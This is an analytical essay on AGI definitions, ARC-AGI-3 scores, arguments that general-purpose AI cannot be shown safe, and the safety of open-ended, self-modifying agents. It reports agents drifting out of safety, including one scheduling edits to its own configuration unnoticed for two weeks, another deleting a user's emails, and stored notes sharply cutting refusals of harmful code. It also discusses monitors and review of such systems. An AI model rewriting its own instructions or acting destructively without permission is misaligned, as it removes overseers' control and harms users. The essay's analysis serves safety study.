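The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The other figures come from Faisal, who also reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2%.

The adapted setup contains no hints about the games and only lets the model keep what it has already worked out. People who play the games also keep their memories between moves, so this setup is arguably the closer comparison with people, though the standard one is better for comparing models from different companies. Constantin's (2026) headline, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, therefore overstates the case against the higher number. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled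 our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported the same effect of the setup on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

When people tailor a system to particular games or benchmarks, a high score can reflect their skill as well as the generality of the system's model. In the foundation's early tests, a harness built at Duke University around particular games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that combines an open model with extensive engineering for these benchmarks. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, though this isn't strictly comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% because the competition uses different games.

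### What a perfect score establishes

GPT-6.2 Astra's result is strong evidence that a general-purpose model can efficiently work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game from its own experience. Its predecessor had already beaten the human baseline on 96% of levels in the adapted setup, using about half as many actions on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models learned to finish the games. In its launch paper, the foundation had also argued that reasoning models were limited to subjects on which they had extensive knowledge. That claim is hard to maintain for games designed to require almost no prior knowledge, unless the developers trained their models on very similar games.

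Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation's report that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two testers finished each one, not that a typical person can. OpenAI estimated from the gameplay logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, so a model at 100% is well ahead of the average person on this test.

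It is much less clear how far the result extends to other kinds of task. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, and a typical human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. A doctor or an engineer learns over years, from feedback that is often late or wrong. ARC-AGI-3 also does not test whether a model keeps a skill after the game ends. ARC Prize accepts that the games do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world and does not regard GPT-6 Astra as AGI. Gary Marcus, a co-author of the ten-domain definition, agrees. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls the result impressive but expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

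Even on the older grid puzzles, models sometimes gave the right answer without fully grasping the rule. *PotARCin* (2026) tested models on five further exercises for each puzzle, including defining the rule, inverting it and generating examples. GPT-5.4 on a low-effort setting produced the correct grid 84.2% of the time but passed all five exercises only 46.6% of the time. Newer models may well do better, but the gap is a reason not to infer a broad ability from success at one task that seems to require it.

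A high score on a measure of learning suggests that a system can acquire skills its developers never tested, depending on what it encounters after release. This makes it harder to list all of the system's capabilities. The measure indicates how seriously to take the possibility of unlisted abilities, but it can't identify them.

The foundation treats its benchmarks as measures of the remaining gap between AI and people, so it replaces them as the gap closes. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require new ideas, in early 2027. It has kept the same definition of AGI, a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, although someone could fairly complain that the changing benchmarks move the goal. A finite set of games cannot show that a system can acquire every skill a human can.

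### Whether any intelligence is general

Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, think attempts to define general intelligence have the wrong target. They argue that human intelligence isn't general. Evolution made people good at what their ancestors needed, such as walking and planning, and people mistake this for generality because they can't perceive what they are unable to do. On this view, people in general are bad at chess. Magnus Carlsen is much less bad than the rest and may be the best human player in history, yet it is not particularly hard to write a program that beats him easily.

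Definitions of AGI can be sorted along two axes. One separates AI that can already do tasks from AI that can learn to do them. The other is which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. Legg and Hutter's definition is about doing anything computable. The ten-domain list is about doing what people can do. OpenAI's charter, which refers to outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, is about doing important human work. Chollet's definition is about learning to do tasks.

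Goldfeder and colleagues require a definition to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible because no system with finite resources could do well at so many tasks, and they reject Morris and colleagues' definition on similar grounds. They argue that OpenAI's definition would need an ever-growing set of benchmarks. They call the definitions of Chollet and of Hendrycks and colleagues inconsistent because a definition based on human abilities is not truly general.

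The charge of inconsistency is mostly about terminology. Hendrycks and colleagues state which abilities they mean, and their test would work just as well under another name. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that the name matters because it leads the field to imitate people, when some of the most valuable tasks are ones people can't do. That is a reasonable concern about research priorities, but the ten-domain score is just as measurable.

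Their alternative is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks outside the human range. They measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. They expect such a system to combine specialised parts, and think that different AIs should handle tasks as different as folding proteins and folding laundry.

SAI has some of the problems its inventors find in AGI. They don't define "useful". Anyone measuring the speed of learning would still have to choose which skills to test, as the designers of ARC-AGI-3 did. And an AI that could learn to beat people at everything they do would satisfy many people's idea of general intelligence. The difference is that SAI doesn't have to have all those skills at once. This makes its range harder to state for safety purposes, because the range includes whatever it could learn next.

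Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already objected to LeCun's view in a December 2025 post on X, writing that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He called brains "extremely general" and argued that, like a Turing machine, they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that humans have neither universal nor general intelligence. They take universal intelligence to mean acting well in all computable environments, and general intelligence, as Hassabis uses the term, to mean adapting to any computable task given enough resources. They doubt that brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, but argue that even if so, people have too little time, memory and attention to handle more than a tiny fraction of possible problems.

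Hassabis's claim concerns what a brain could learn without practical limits, and Goldfeder and colleagues' concerns what it can learn with them, so both could be right. We can't infer much from either claim about how capable an AI might be. A laptop is also equivalent to a Turing machine, apart from its finite memory, and that doesn't make it intelligent. A mind that can learn only a small fraction of possible problems may not be missing much. For example, there are 2^1,024 rules (a number with 309 digits) that turn ten yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output, and nearly all are arbitrary tables that nobody could learn except by memorising every entry.

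### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to a mathematical result, the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for search and optimisation in 1997. It concerns algorithms that look for good values of an unknown function f by checking one point after another, without checking any point twice. The function assigns one of finitely many values to each of finitely many points. For any two such algorithms A and B, and any sequence of values y₁, …, yₘ that they might see in their first m checks,

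Σ P(y₁, …, yₘ | f, A) = Σ P(y₁, …, yₘ | f, B)

where both sums run over every possible function f. Averaged over all functions with equal weight, the two algorithms see good values equally often, so neither is better.

For example, if three boxes each contain either a prize or nothing, there are eight possible arrangements. A player who may open two boxes will find both empty in two of those arrangements, whichever two they open and in whatever order. The player therefore finds at least one prize in the other six, whatever strategy they use.

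Now suppose that boxes 1 and 2 always have the same contents, so only four arrangements remain. A player who opens boxes 1 and 2 finds a prize in two of them, while one who opens boxes 1 and 3 finds a prize in three. The second strategy is better because it uses a regularity in the problem. Wolpert and Macready's result holds when there is no such regularity, for example when every possible function counts equally.

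The theorem refutes the idea that a single method could beat all others on every conceivable problem, but none of the definitions in dispute requires this. Hendrycks et al. and Morris et al. consider only cognitive tasks that people do. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, and the weights shrink so fast that a finite number of environments carries almost all of the total. A finite program could therefore in principle come close to the maximum score, although it might be impossibly large. SAI also needs a restriction, because no search method is faster than any other when averaged over all possible functions. Goldfeder et al. supply one by counting only useful tasks.

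Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This argument is not decisive, because tasks overlap. Someone who learns algebra can use it in physics, accounting and programming. But training on one task sometimes makes a model worse at another, and they point to AlphaFold, which made large gains in predicting protein structures because its designers built it for that job.

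So the theorem doesn't settle whether one system can be excellent at most of what people care about. That depends empirically on how much structure those tasks share. The results of 2026 favour generality more than Goldfeder and colleagues expected. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the same model scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a computer-security test. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that such a model succeeds by developing specialised parts internally, as they accept an AI that folds both proteins and laundry might. But then they disagree with advocates of AGI about how to build the system, while both sides expect it to have a very wide range.

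## The case that a system without a defined purpose cannot be shown to be safe

Advocates of AGI see a very wide range of abilities as the point of building it, but Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres consider that range a reason not to build it. Their 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday* makes one argument about engineering and another about ideology, and the engineering argument does not depend on the ideological one.

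### The engineering argument

Laid out step by step, the engineering argument is:

1. To show that a system is safe enough to use, someone has to test it under conditions that represent its use, against a specification of what it should and should not do.
2. An AGI is supposed to do any task in any setting, so it has no such specification.
3. Therefore nobody can show that an AGI is safe enough to use.
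4. People should not build a system that could do serious harm if nobody can show that it is safe.
5. Therefore people should not build an AGI. They should build systems with a defined purpose instead.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) repeats the argument that AGI is hard to test. Engineers check how a system works under "standard operating conditions", which are hard to identify if its makers advertise it as able to learn and act in any environment.

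A simple calculation shows why those conditions matter. Suppose a hospital tests a diagnostic tool on 3,000 scans, drawn at random from the kind it will meet in use, and finds no serious errors. The hospital can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1 in 1,000, because a tool with that rate would get through the test without an error only about 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.001)^3,000 ≈ 0.05

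The calculation fails if the test scans don't represent the ones the tool will be used on. If nobody can say what inputs a system will receive, 3,000 good results are still encouraging, but they don't establish its error rate in use.

Gebru and Torres also claim more than their premises support. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their paper, quotes them as calling current systems "unscoped and thus unsafe". But a system that nobody can test properly may still be harmless. The premises support only the weaker claim that nobody can show it is safe, so the argument depends heavily on premise 4, an ethical judgement about who should bear the burden of proof. Someone who expects AGI to cure many diseases might accept some untested risk. Accepting it is harder to justify if the harm would be irreversible and fall on people who never agreed to it.

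The ideological argument is about why people want AGI. Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and they trace all seven to Anglo-American eugenics. According to their paper's project page, DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they believe that discriminatory attitudes from that tradition remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. Their evidence includes writings by leading figures, histories of eugenics and reporting on financial ties. This argument doesn't affect the first three premises, because an AGI would be equally hard to test whatever its builders' motives.

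Researchers with different concerns have also questioned whether testing is enough. Cohen, Kolt and Bengio wrote in *Science* that governance should address AI systems that "cannot be safely tested". Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which treats loss of control over AI as a serious risk. Gebru and Torres think companies use such warnings to avoid accountability for harm they already cause.

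### AGI as a goal for research

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues apply a similar criticism to research. They use the term "generality debt" for relying on a tool's flexibility to postpone decisions about what it is for. The term comes from technical debt, the shortcuts in software that take more work to fix later. They list eight things that machine-learning researchers mean by generality, such as performing many tasks, coping with unfamiliar data or surprising people. They complain that most papers don't define the word.

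A definition of AGI can also use a financial target instead of a purpose. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in 2023 to treat AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits, a definition that a safety tester could not use.

They recommend that researchers pursue many specific goals instead of AGI. But they concede that a better definition might avoid some of the problems, and they can't rule out that someone will solve the rest while keeping AGI as the goal. The ten-domain list by Hendrycks and colleagues, published later that year, is more specific than a profit target, but it doesn't meet the first premise because it leaves out what an AGI must not do and where people will use it.

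### Safety depends on the setting

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that studies equipment, staff and procedures together. In this field, safety is a property of the whole system in its setting, distinct from the reliability of any one part. An AI model that predicts the weather for airlines will sometimes be wrong, but flying can still be safe because crews get live measurements and train for sudden changes. A facial recognition system may be extremely accurate and still do grave harm if its owner uses it to persecute a minority.

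Dobbe also draws on Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, who described a "curse of flexibility". Software is not limited by the strength of materials, as physical machines are, so developers can keep adding functions and patching faults until nobody understands the result. Leveson thought the most serious problems arise when nobody knows what the software should do, or even what it should not do. Dobbe regards generative AI as the extreme case. Its developers understand little of how a large model works, and they sell it to other companies to build products on, so they are far removed from the people who know the settings where it is used.

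Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, but recommends only that people use simpler models or other solutions in many safety-critical settings.

The reasoning supports the recommendation better than it supports the slogan. If safety depends on the setting, a narrow model isn't safe in isolation either, and the weather example shows that good procedures can make up for an unreliable part. They could do the same for a general-purpose model, but whoever designs them has to know which failures to prepare for. Pilots can train for a wrong forecast because they know what bad weather does to an aircraft. A hospital that lets its staff use a chatbot for anything has many more failures to consider, and nobody has listed them.

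### Specialised systems and Stein's paradox

El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) offer a more constructive version of the argument in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*. They call a system general if outsiders can ask it to do many different tasks, and specialised if it offers only a few well-specified services, even if it is extremely complicated inside. El-Mhamdi and Tighanimine also co-wrote the paper on AGI as a research goal, so the two works are not independent.

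Specialisation makes a part easier to study. The function SHA-256 does one job, which is to turn any file into a short fingerprint. Researchers have examined it for decades, and nearly all complex software now relies on it. Specialisation also makes it clear what access a part needs. A model that only answers questions about text does not need the internet, the webcam or the user's files. If someone hacks it, the damage is limited to what it had access to.

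El-Mhamdi and colleagues also argue that generality makes attacks easier. A general model needs very varied training data, which makes malicious examples harder to spot. It also accepts long and varied instructions, so an attacker has more ways to get around its safety training.

They then consider a statistical argument for generality, Stein's paradox, which is about estimating three or more unrelated quantities at once. Suppose someone takes one measurement of each of ten quantities, with independent, bell-shaped errors of variance 1. If each measurement x serves as the estimate of its own quantity, the expected total of the squared errors is 10. Now multiply all ten measurements by the same number:

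1 − 8 ÷ (x₁² + x₂² + … + x₁₀²)

The expected total is now below 10, whatever the true values are, and it is only 2 if they are all 0. Estimating the quantities together therefore beats estimating them separately, even if they are unrelated. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that a similar effect may help explain why models that learn from many kinds of data perform so well.

They reply that the result ignores the cost of computing and assumes the data is safe to learn from. Online platforms, for example, pool users' data to recommend to each user what similar users liked. This improves the recommendations, but it also lets fake accounts influence what billions of people see. Combining datasets can also make it easier to identify the people in them.

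The point about cost is weak when developers are willing to spend enormous sums on large models, but the point about unsafe data is stronger. A reply more directly about safety is that Stein's result guarantees an improvement only in the total expected squared error. If nine of the true values are 0 and the tenth is 5, the total falls from 10 to about 8, but the expected squared error for the tenth rises from 1 to about 2.7. If the tenth quantity is the dose of a dangerous drug, that increase may matter more than the lower total.

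Stein's paradox is also compatible with specialisation as El-Mhamdi and colleagues define it, because the paradox concerns what a system learns from, while their definition concerns what users can ask it to do. A developer could train a model on every kind of data and still offer only one service.

Some strong advocates of specification admit that some tasks can't be fully specified. They suspect that some would need a specification of more than a million lines of code. Others, such as moderating online content, provoke disagreement about the right answer. They propose specifying who decides, and how. No society has written down the correct punishment for every crime, but constitutions set out how to make and change the law. Similarly, WeBuildAI, a project that allocates food donations, gives donors, recipients, volunteers and the charity a say in how its algorithm chooses. This is a sensible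 answer for contested tasks, and it means that even these advocates will accept some systems without a complete specification.

### What building a narrow tool forces people to do

Policing offers a practical comparison between narrow and general tools. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that older AI tools owed much of their safety to the work of building them. They present no new experiment, but their account of that work is convincing.

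Suppose a police force wants software to predict who will reoffend. The developers have to decide what counts as reoffending and collect past cases with known outcomes. To train the model, they have to measure how often it is wrong, so they can also compare its error rates for different ethnic groups. The output is a score, so it is fairly clear where the software's contribution ends and the officer's responsibility begins. The work is also slow and expensive, so there are few enough such tools for regulators and outside researchers to examine them.

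A police officer can ask a general-purpose model for an assessment without anyone first defining the task, collecting cases or measuring errors. A careful force can still take these steps, but they have become optional, and a new use requires only a prompt.

Relins and Birks also doubt that human review can replace this work. An officer can weigh a risk score against facts the software didn't have. A fluent summary of 200 pages of evidence is harder to check, because the officer may have to read all 200 pages to notice an omission, and then the summary has saved no time. They don't think keeping AI out of high-stakes decisions is enough either, because a summary of an incident may look like routine paperwork until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether a child needs protection.

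They recommend using narrow tools where feasible and pausing the operational use of general-purpose AI in policing until researchers have tested it on specific police tasks. An independent body would decide when the evidence was sufficient.

The history of narrow tools weakens the comparison somewhat. Relins and Birks acknowledge that crime prediction and facial recognition have had serious problems with bias and accuracy. Even when makers have to measure a tool's errors, they may not measure the right ones, and the police may not act on the results. But outside researchers could demonstrate many of those failures because the tools had defined tasks, an advantage that a general-purpose assistant lacks.

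### People, computers and operating systems

Premise 1 is too strong, because people rely on many things that have no full specification. Nobody can list everything a doctor might do, but patients accept this partly because medical schools examine doctors, regulators can take away their licences and courts can make them pay for negligence. Rules also restrict what each doctor may do. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that a general practitioner has less freedom to operate on an eye than an ophthalmologist has. These safeguards rest on long experience of how people behave and fail.

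AI has some equivalents. A developer can examine a model much more thoroughly than a medical school can examine a student, for example by giving it the same case a thousand times with small changes. The developer can also withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, and courts can hold the developer liable.

Other safeguards used for people work less well for models. An exam is good evidence about a person because human abilities tend to be correlated, but models can solve a puzzle and then fail simple exercises on the rule behind it. A doctor's mistaken belief affects only that doctor's patients, whereas a fault in a popular model may affect millions of people on the same day. Models also can't be deterred by the threat of losing a licence or career.

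Computers are general in a different way. Their makers can't list what people will use them for, but they specify what the processor does with each instruction. An operating system has documented functions that other programs can call, and permissions that control which files those programs can read. Operating systems still have faults despite these specifications, and Claude Mythos Preview has found many of them. People accept the faults because most do limited damage and the manufacturer can repair them.

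Permissions work for AI too, since a model with no access to email can't send any. But specifying the basic operations helps much less. A language model also runs on simple, fully specified arithmetic, but nobody can work out from it how the model will respond to a new request. A model can also supply expertise that an ordinary computer cannot. A sufficiently capable one might explain to a novice how to make a biological weapon and correct the novice's mistakes.

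So people accept unspecified things when they know roughly how those things fail and can limit or repair the damage. This makes the argument against AGI weak for an assistant that drafts letters and much stronger for a system that could cause a catastrophe, because lawsuits, lost licences and software patches mostly come after the harm is done. A defined purpose isn't enough to make a system safe either, since a program built only to design poisons would have a very clear specification and still be dangerous.

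### Defining each deployment instead of the model

One possible compromise is to leave the model general but specify each use. A police force could restrict a general-purpose model to sorting incident reports into five categories, with no access to other systems. It could then test the model on 3,000 reports that officers had already sorted. The reasoning about the hospital scans would apply, and the force could compare error rates for different groups of people, as it would with a narrow tool.

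Relins and Birks reject this compromise. They argue that classification should follow "the model, not the wrapper", so that any tool built on a general-purpose model counts as general-purpose, even if the model does only one step, such as extracting names and dates from a report. This seems too strict for a task with a fixed set of answers, because an error rate measured on representative cases is valid however the developer trained the model. They are more persuasive about changes to the model, since test results for one version may not hold for the next. And many of the uses that attract police forces, such as summarising intelligence, have no fixed set of answers to test against.

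Restricting a model's access also leaves some risk in what people and programs do with its output. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of a language model whose email replies are sent without any check. An attacker can exploit it to spread spam from one account to the next, even though the model only writes text.

The compromise of defining a use for a general model does least to address dangerous capabilities. A model that can find flaws in web browsers can still do so when its official job is to sort police reports. Someone who steals the model, or finds a prompt that gets round its instructions, can use it for something else. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview gave the model a defined use, but the protection came from controlling who had access. A company that sells a chatbot for whatever its customers want can't define the use in this way without changing the product.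 To guard against dangerous capabilities, it would have to limit what the model can do or keep it away from people who might misuse it.

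## The case for guiding open-ended systems while they develop

An error rate measured on 3,000 police reports applies to the version of the model that sorted them. If a system rewrites its own instructions or memory every night, that error rate may soon be out of date. Ecoffet and colleagues, and later Sheth and colleagues, therefore want safety work to cover the process that produces each new version and to continue for as long as that process runs.

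### Where results can depart from intent

Someone who wants an accurate classifier can reward accuracy. The designer of an open-ended search has less direct control, because the designer sets up conditions and hopes that something good develops. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the role to regulating an economy or deciding how to allocate research funds. They distinguish three levels:

- The ideal objective is what the designer wants, including that nobody gets hurt.
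- The explicit incentives are what the search actually rewards.
- The agent incentives are what the resulting agents pursue, if they can learn for themselves.

The explicit incentives may not match the ideal objective. For example, a robot vacuum rewarded for collecting dirt could puncture its bag and collect the same dirt over and over. In open-ended search this mismatch is partly deliberate, because the incentives are a guess about what will lead to useful inventions. The agents may then acquire drives that serve the explicit incentives during the search but no longer do so when conditions change.

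Ecoffet and colleagues' main example is biological evolution, which they analyse as if its ideal objective were beneficial general intelligence. Its explicit incentive was only to survive and reproduce, but humans pursue neither survival nor reproduction single-mindedly. They have hunger and sexual desire, which helped their ancestors reproduce, but many now use birth control, and in rich countries more people die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

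Many AI safety researchers would treat this as a warning about agents that drift from their incentives. Ecoffet and colleagues also see a benefit, because people who cared only about reproducing could not have pursued justice, love or creativity for their own sake. They contrast humans with the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary superintelligent AI that would cover the planet in paperclips even though it understood that the goal was trivial. It may therefore be desirable for an open-ended search to produce agents that outgrow its incentives.

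The example of evolution offers limited reassurance because humans are judging a process that produced them. If AI developers take evolution's place, AIs that outgrow their incentives might approve of their new values while people do not. Ecoffet and colleagues recognise that safety may depend on whether such agents would share human values or respect people's moral worth. They suggest this is more likely if there are objective moral truths that an agent could discover by reasoning. But philosophers dispute whether such truths exist, and an agent could know a moral truth without acting on it.

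### Creativity and control

Ecoffet and colleagues imagine two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and restricts what they tell each other. The controlled society would probably make slow progress, but the free one might publish a better way to make biological weapons. Real societies have found compromises. Security researchers, for instance, often tell a manufacturer about a software flaw before they tell the public.

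Animal breeding and the release of species into new habitats offer some evidence about how far people can steer an evolving system. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But "killer bees" came from an attempt to increase honey production, and the cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the intended problem. Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that people can sometimes shape the products of evolution very effectively, but should be humble about predicting what happens in a complex ecology.

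The fox breeders chose the parents of each generation and kept the animals in captivity, but nobody could do either with the bees and toads once they were loose. A few anecdotes can't establish a rule, but they suggest that repeated guidance under containment works better than careful preparation followed by release.

Ecoffet and colleagues make few confident recommendations and mostly propose experiments. In one, researchers would run a search for a fixed time, copy it, and let the copies continue with different random numbers. If the copies soon produced very different things, that would suggest chance affects the results too much for anyone to predict them. In another, novelty search would have to find as many behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall.

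*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes a coding agent that can modify only a small added component and the software around a frozen model. Each modification must pass a statistical test. With two strong models, the full system solved four and five more of 52 software problems than a control version did. But Sengupta acknowledges that the tests can only select among behaviours the frozen model already produces, so the design excludes much of the novelty that advocates of open-endedness want.

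### When a safety certificate lapses

Sheth and colleagues treat safety as something a system can lose over time. With R_t(A) again standing for the harm expected from artifact A at time t, and ε for the acceptable limit, a certificate fails if there are times t < t′ < t* such that

R_t(A_t′) ≤ ε and R_t(A_t*) > ε

Suppose the limit is 1 unit of harm. After seeing ten artifacts, the observer expects 0.2 units from artifact 11 and 3 units from artifact 50. A certificate based on artifact 11 should not cover artifact 50.

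Both estimates use what the observer knows at time t, so the observer can already tell that artifact 50 is too risky. The condition is a good reason to give certificates an expiry date, but it doesn't describe a nasty surprise. A better description of a surprise would be an artifact that looks safe now and dangerous later:

R_t(A_t*) ≤ ε and R_t′(A_t*) > ε

Probability theory limits how often an estimate of harm can start below a threshold ε and later rise above it, provided the observer forgets nothing and makes estimates that are accurate on average. Today's estimate must equal the average of the estimates the observer might hold later, and harm can't be negative. So if today's estimate is ε/10, the chance that it will ever rise above ε is at most one in ten. A wide safety margin gives protection only if the estimates are accurate on average, which is doubtful for a system unlike any before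 it.

Experimental evidence suggests that an agent can become less safe as it changes. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent work on software problems for three rounds and store summaries of its strategies. With these notes, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4% without them, and the success rate of the harmful requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's weights did not change. Some of the drop in refusals may come from adding long notes about coding to the prompt, regardless of what the agent had learned.

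Shao and colleagues also tracked models that trained for 200 steps on problems they had set themselves. They tested safety every ten steps and found a clear decline. *SEABench* (2026) compares each agent that updates itself with a matching control agent that doesn't. These agents can become less safe just by changing, even if they aren't open-ended in the strict sense.

Sheth and colleagues list seven risks of open-ended AI:

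- People can't foresee which artifacts will be harmful.
- Freedom to explore makes a system harder to steer, and earlier guidance goes out of date.
- The system's values may drift, or parts that are safe separately may interact badly.
- Results are hard to reproduce or trace to a cause.
- Long searches may waste resources. FunSearch, a program that searches for mathematical discoveries, needed about a million iterations to find a useful new rule for packing bins.
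- Inventions may arrive faster than society can adapt, mislead people or change their values, and it may be unclear who is responsible for harm.
- Developers have to trade off speed, novelty and safety.

Some of the examples involve OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. One OpenClaw agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Regular review could catch this kind of failure. Another agent deleted a user's emails after compressing its memory and losing an instruction to ask first. That is weaker evidence about open-endedness, since an agent that never learned anything could lose an instruction in the same way.

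Sheth and colleagues also say that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety must make the third worse. They don't prove this, and there are plausible exceptions. For example, replacing a leaky test environment with a secure one may make a system safer without slowing it down or narrowing its search.

### Whether novelty makes harm unforeseeable

Unpredictability, the first risk on the list, is central to the argument that open-ended AI needs its own kind of safety work. Sheth and colleagues use Hughes and colleagues' definition, under which an open-ended system always goes on to produce artifacts that are harder to predict. They infer that unpredictability is built into these systems and undermines people's ability to anticipate harm, but this inference has two gaps.

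The novelty condition concerns an observer who stopped learning at time t. Hughes and colleagues relate it to "potential surprise" in economics, which is how surprised someone would be by an outcome if they still saw the world as they do today. But reviewers can keep learning, and the learnability condition requires that further learning improve their predictions of any given artifact.

The two conditions together don't determine how well an up-to-date reviewer can predict the next artifact. Each formula below satisfies both:

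| Expected loss for artifact T after seeing t | Loss for the next artifact, t = 10 | t = 100 | t = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 2^−(T − t) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1 − 2^−(T − t)) ÷ t | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| T − t/2 | 6 | 51 | 501 |

The reviewer's predictions of the next artifact never improve in the first row, become almost perfect in the second and get steadily worse in the third. Only measurements of a particular system could show which pattern it follows.

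The other gap is that how well people can predict a system's output doesn't determine how much harm it can do. Nobody can predict a superhuman Go program's next move, but it is harmless because everyone knows it will be a legal move on a board. A reviewer might correctly predict 9,999 lines of a 10,000-line program and miss the one that deletes a hospital's records. The prediction loss would be tiny despite the enormous harm. Sheth and colleagues concede that alignment is "not derivable from novelty and learnability alone", and the same is true of harm.

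The argument would be stronger if the loss measured the observer's error in predicting harm. Novelty would then mean that estimates of harm become less accurate the further ahead the observer looks. Hughes and colleagues' definition allows that choice of loss, but a system that is novel in its designs or proofs may not be novel in this sense. For example, a system confined to a secure simulation might keep producing surprising designs while the harm it could do stayed small.

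Sheth and colleagues also argue that ordinary reinforcement learning is easier to predict because it has a fixed reward, which open-ended AI lacks. But AlphaGo had a fixed reward and still counts as open-ended.

There is still a good argument for frequent review. In the first row of the table, a reviewer who catches up after every artifact never faces a loss above 0.5. If the system produces three artifacts between reviews, the loss for the last of them is 0.875, and with ten it is 0.999. In every row, learnability guarantees that the reviewer predicts any given artifact better after catching up. Developers should therefore limit how far a system can run between reviews, and keep its products contained until someone has checked them. No general procedure can decide what every possible program will do, but reviewers only have to judge the artifacts in front of them, and can reject any they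 don't understand.

### Whether people can keep up

Review works only if the reviewers understand what the system produces. Hughes and colleagues treat this understanding as a minimum requirement for any open-ended system worth building. As the system's products become more complex, people may lose the ability to oversee it and learn from it. Hughes and colleagues suggest designing systems that explain themselves or aim to teach, and using automated methods to interpret what a system has learned.

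Speed matters as well as complexity. If a system produces 100 designs a day and people can study only ten, they will be 2,700 designs behind after 30 days. Sheth and colleagues propose that cheap automated monitors screen everything and pass suspicious cases to more capable and expensive reviewers. The hard part is that the monitors have to be good at detecting new kinds of danger.

People also need to direct the system. Hughes and colleagues write that an open-ended search may have no clear objective to adjust, and could keep producing obscure theorems or useless proteins. They want the system to alert people to unexpected and possibly important results. No one yet knows how to steer such a system effectively without ending its open-endedness.

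Even a system that people have learned a lot from may have undiscovered weaknesses. Researchers found strategies, simple enough for amateurs to learn, that beat programs modelled on AlphaZero. Hughes and colleagues cite this to show that an open-ended system need not explore a problem fully. The finding also means reviewers can't assume that years of watching a system play well will reveal how it fails.

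### Reviewing a system that keeps changing

Repeated review gives a dangerous version more chances to slip through. Suppose an unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing each review. If a system produces 20 unsafe versions, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) deals with a similar problem by setting an error budget for the whole run. With a budget of 5%, for example, the first review could have a 2.5% chance of error, the next 1.25%, and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. The method certifies improvement on a stated objective, which may have nothing to do with safety, but the arithmetic would work for safety tests too. To show that serious errors occur less than once in 1,000 uses, the first version would have to pass about 3,700 representative tests with no serious errors, and the tenth about 9,900. Running that many tests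 is expensive but often feasible, though it doesn't help if the tests omit something the new version can do.

An agent's certificate could lose validity over time or when the agent or its environment changes. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes multiplying an agent's certified score by e^(−λΔt), where Δt is the time since certification and λ is the rate of decay. If λ is 0.01 per day, a score of 0.9 falls to 0.6 after about 41 days. The paper also proposes random audits, which become more likely the longer an agent goes without one. But elapsed time is a poor guide to how much an agent has changed, since an agent might rewrite itself 100 times in an afternoon or not at all for a year. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes certificates that can become invalid when the agent's technical specifications or its environment change. This is more sensible, although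 an agent that changes constantly would always need a new certificate unless someone defined which changes were too small to matter.

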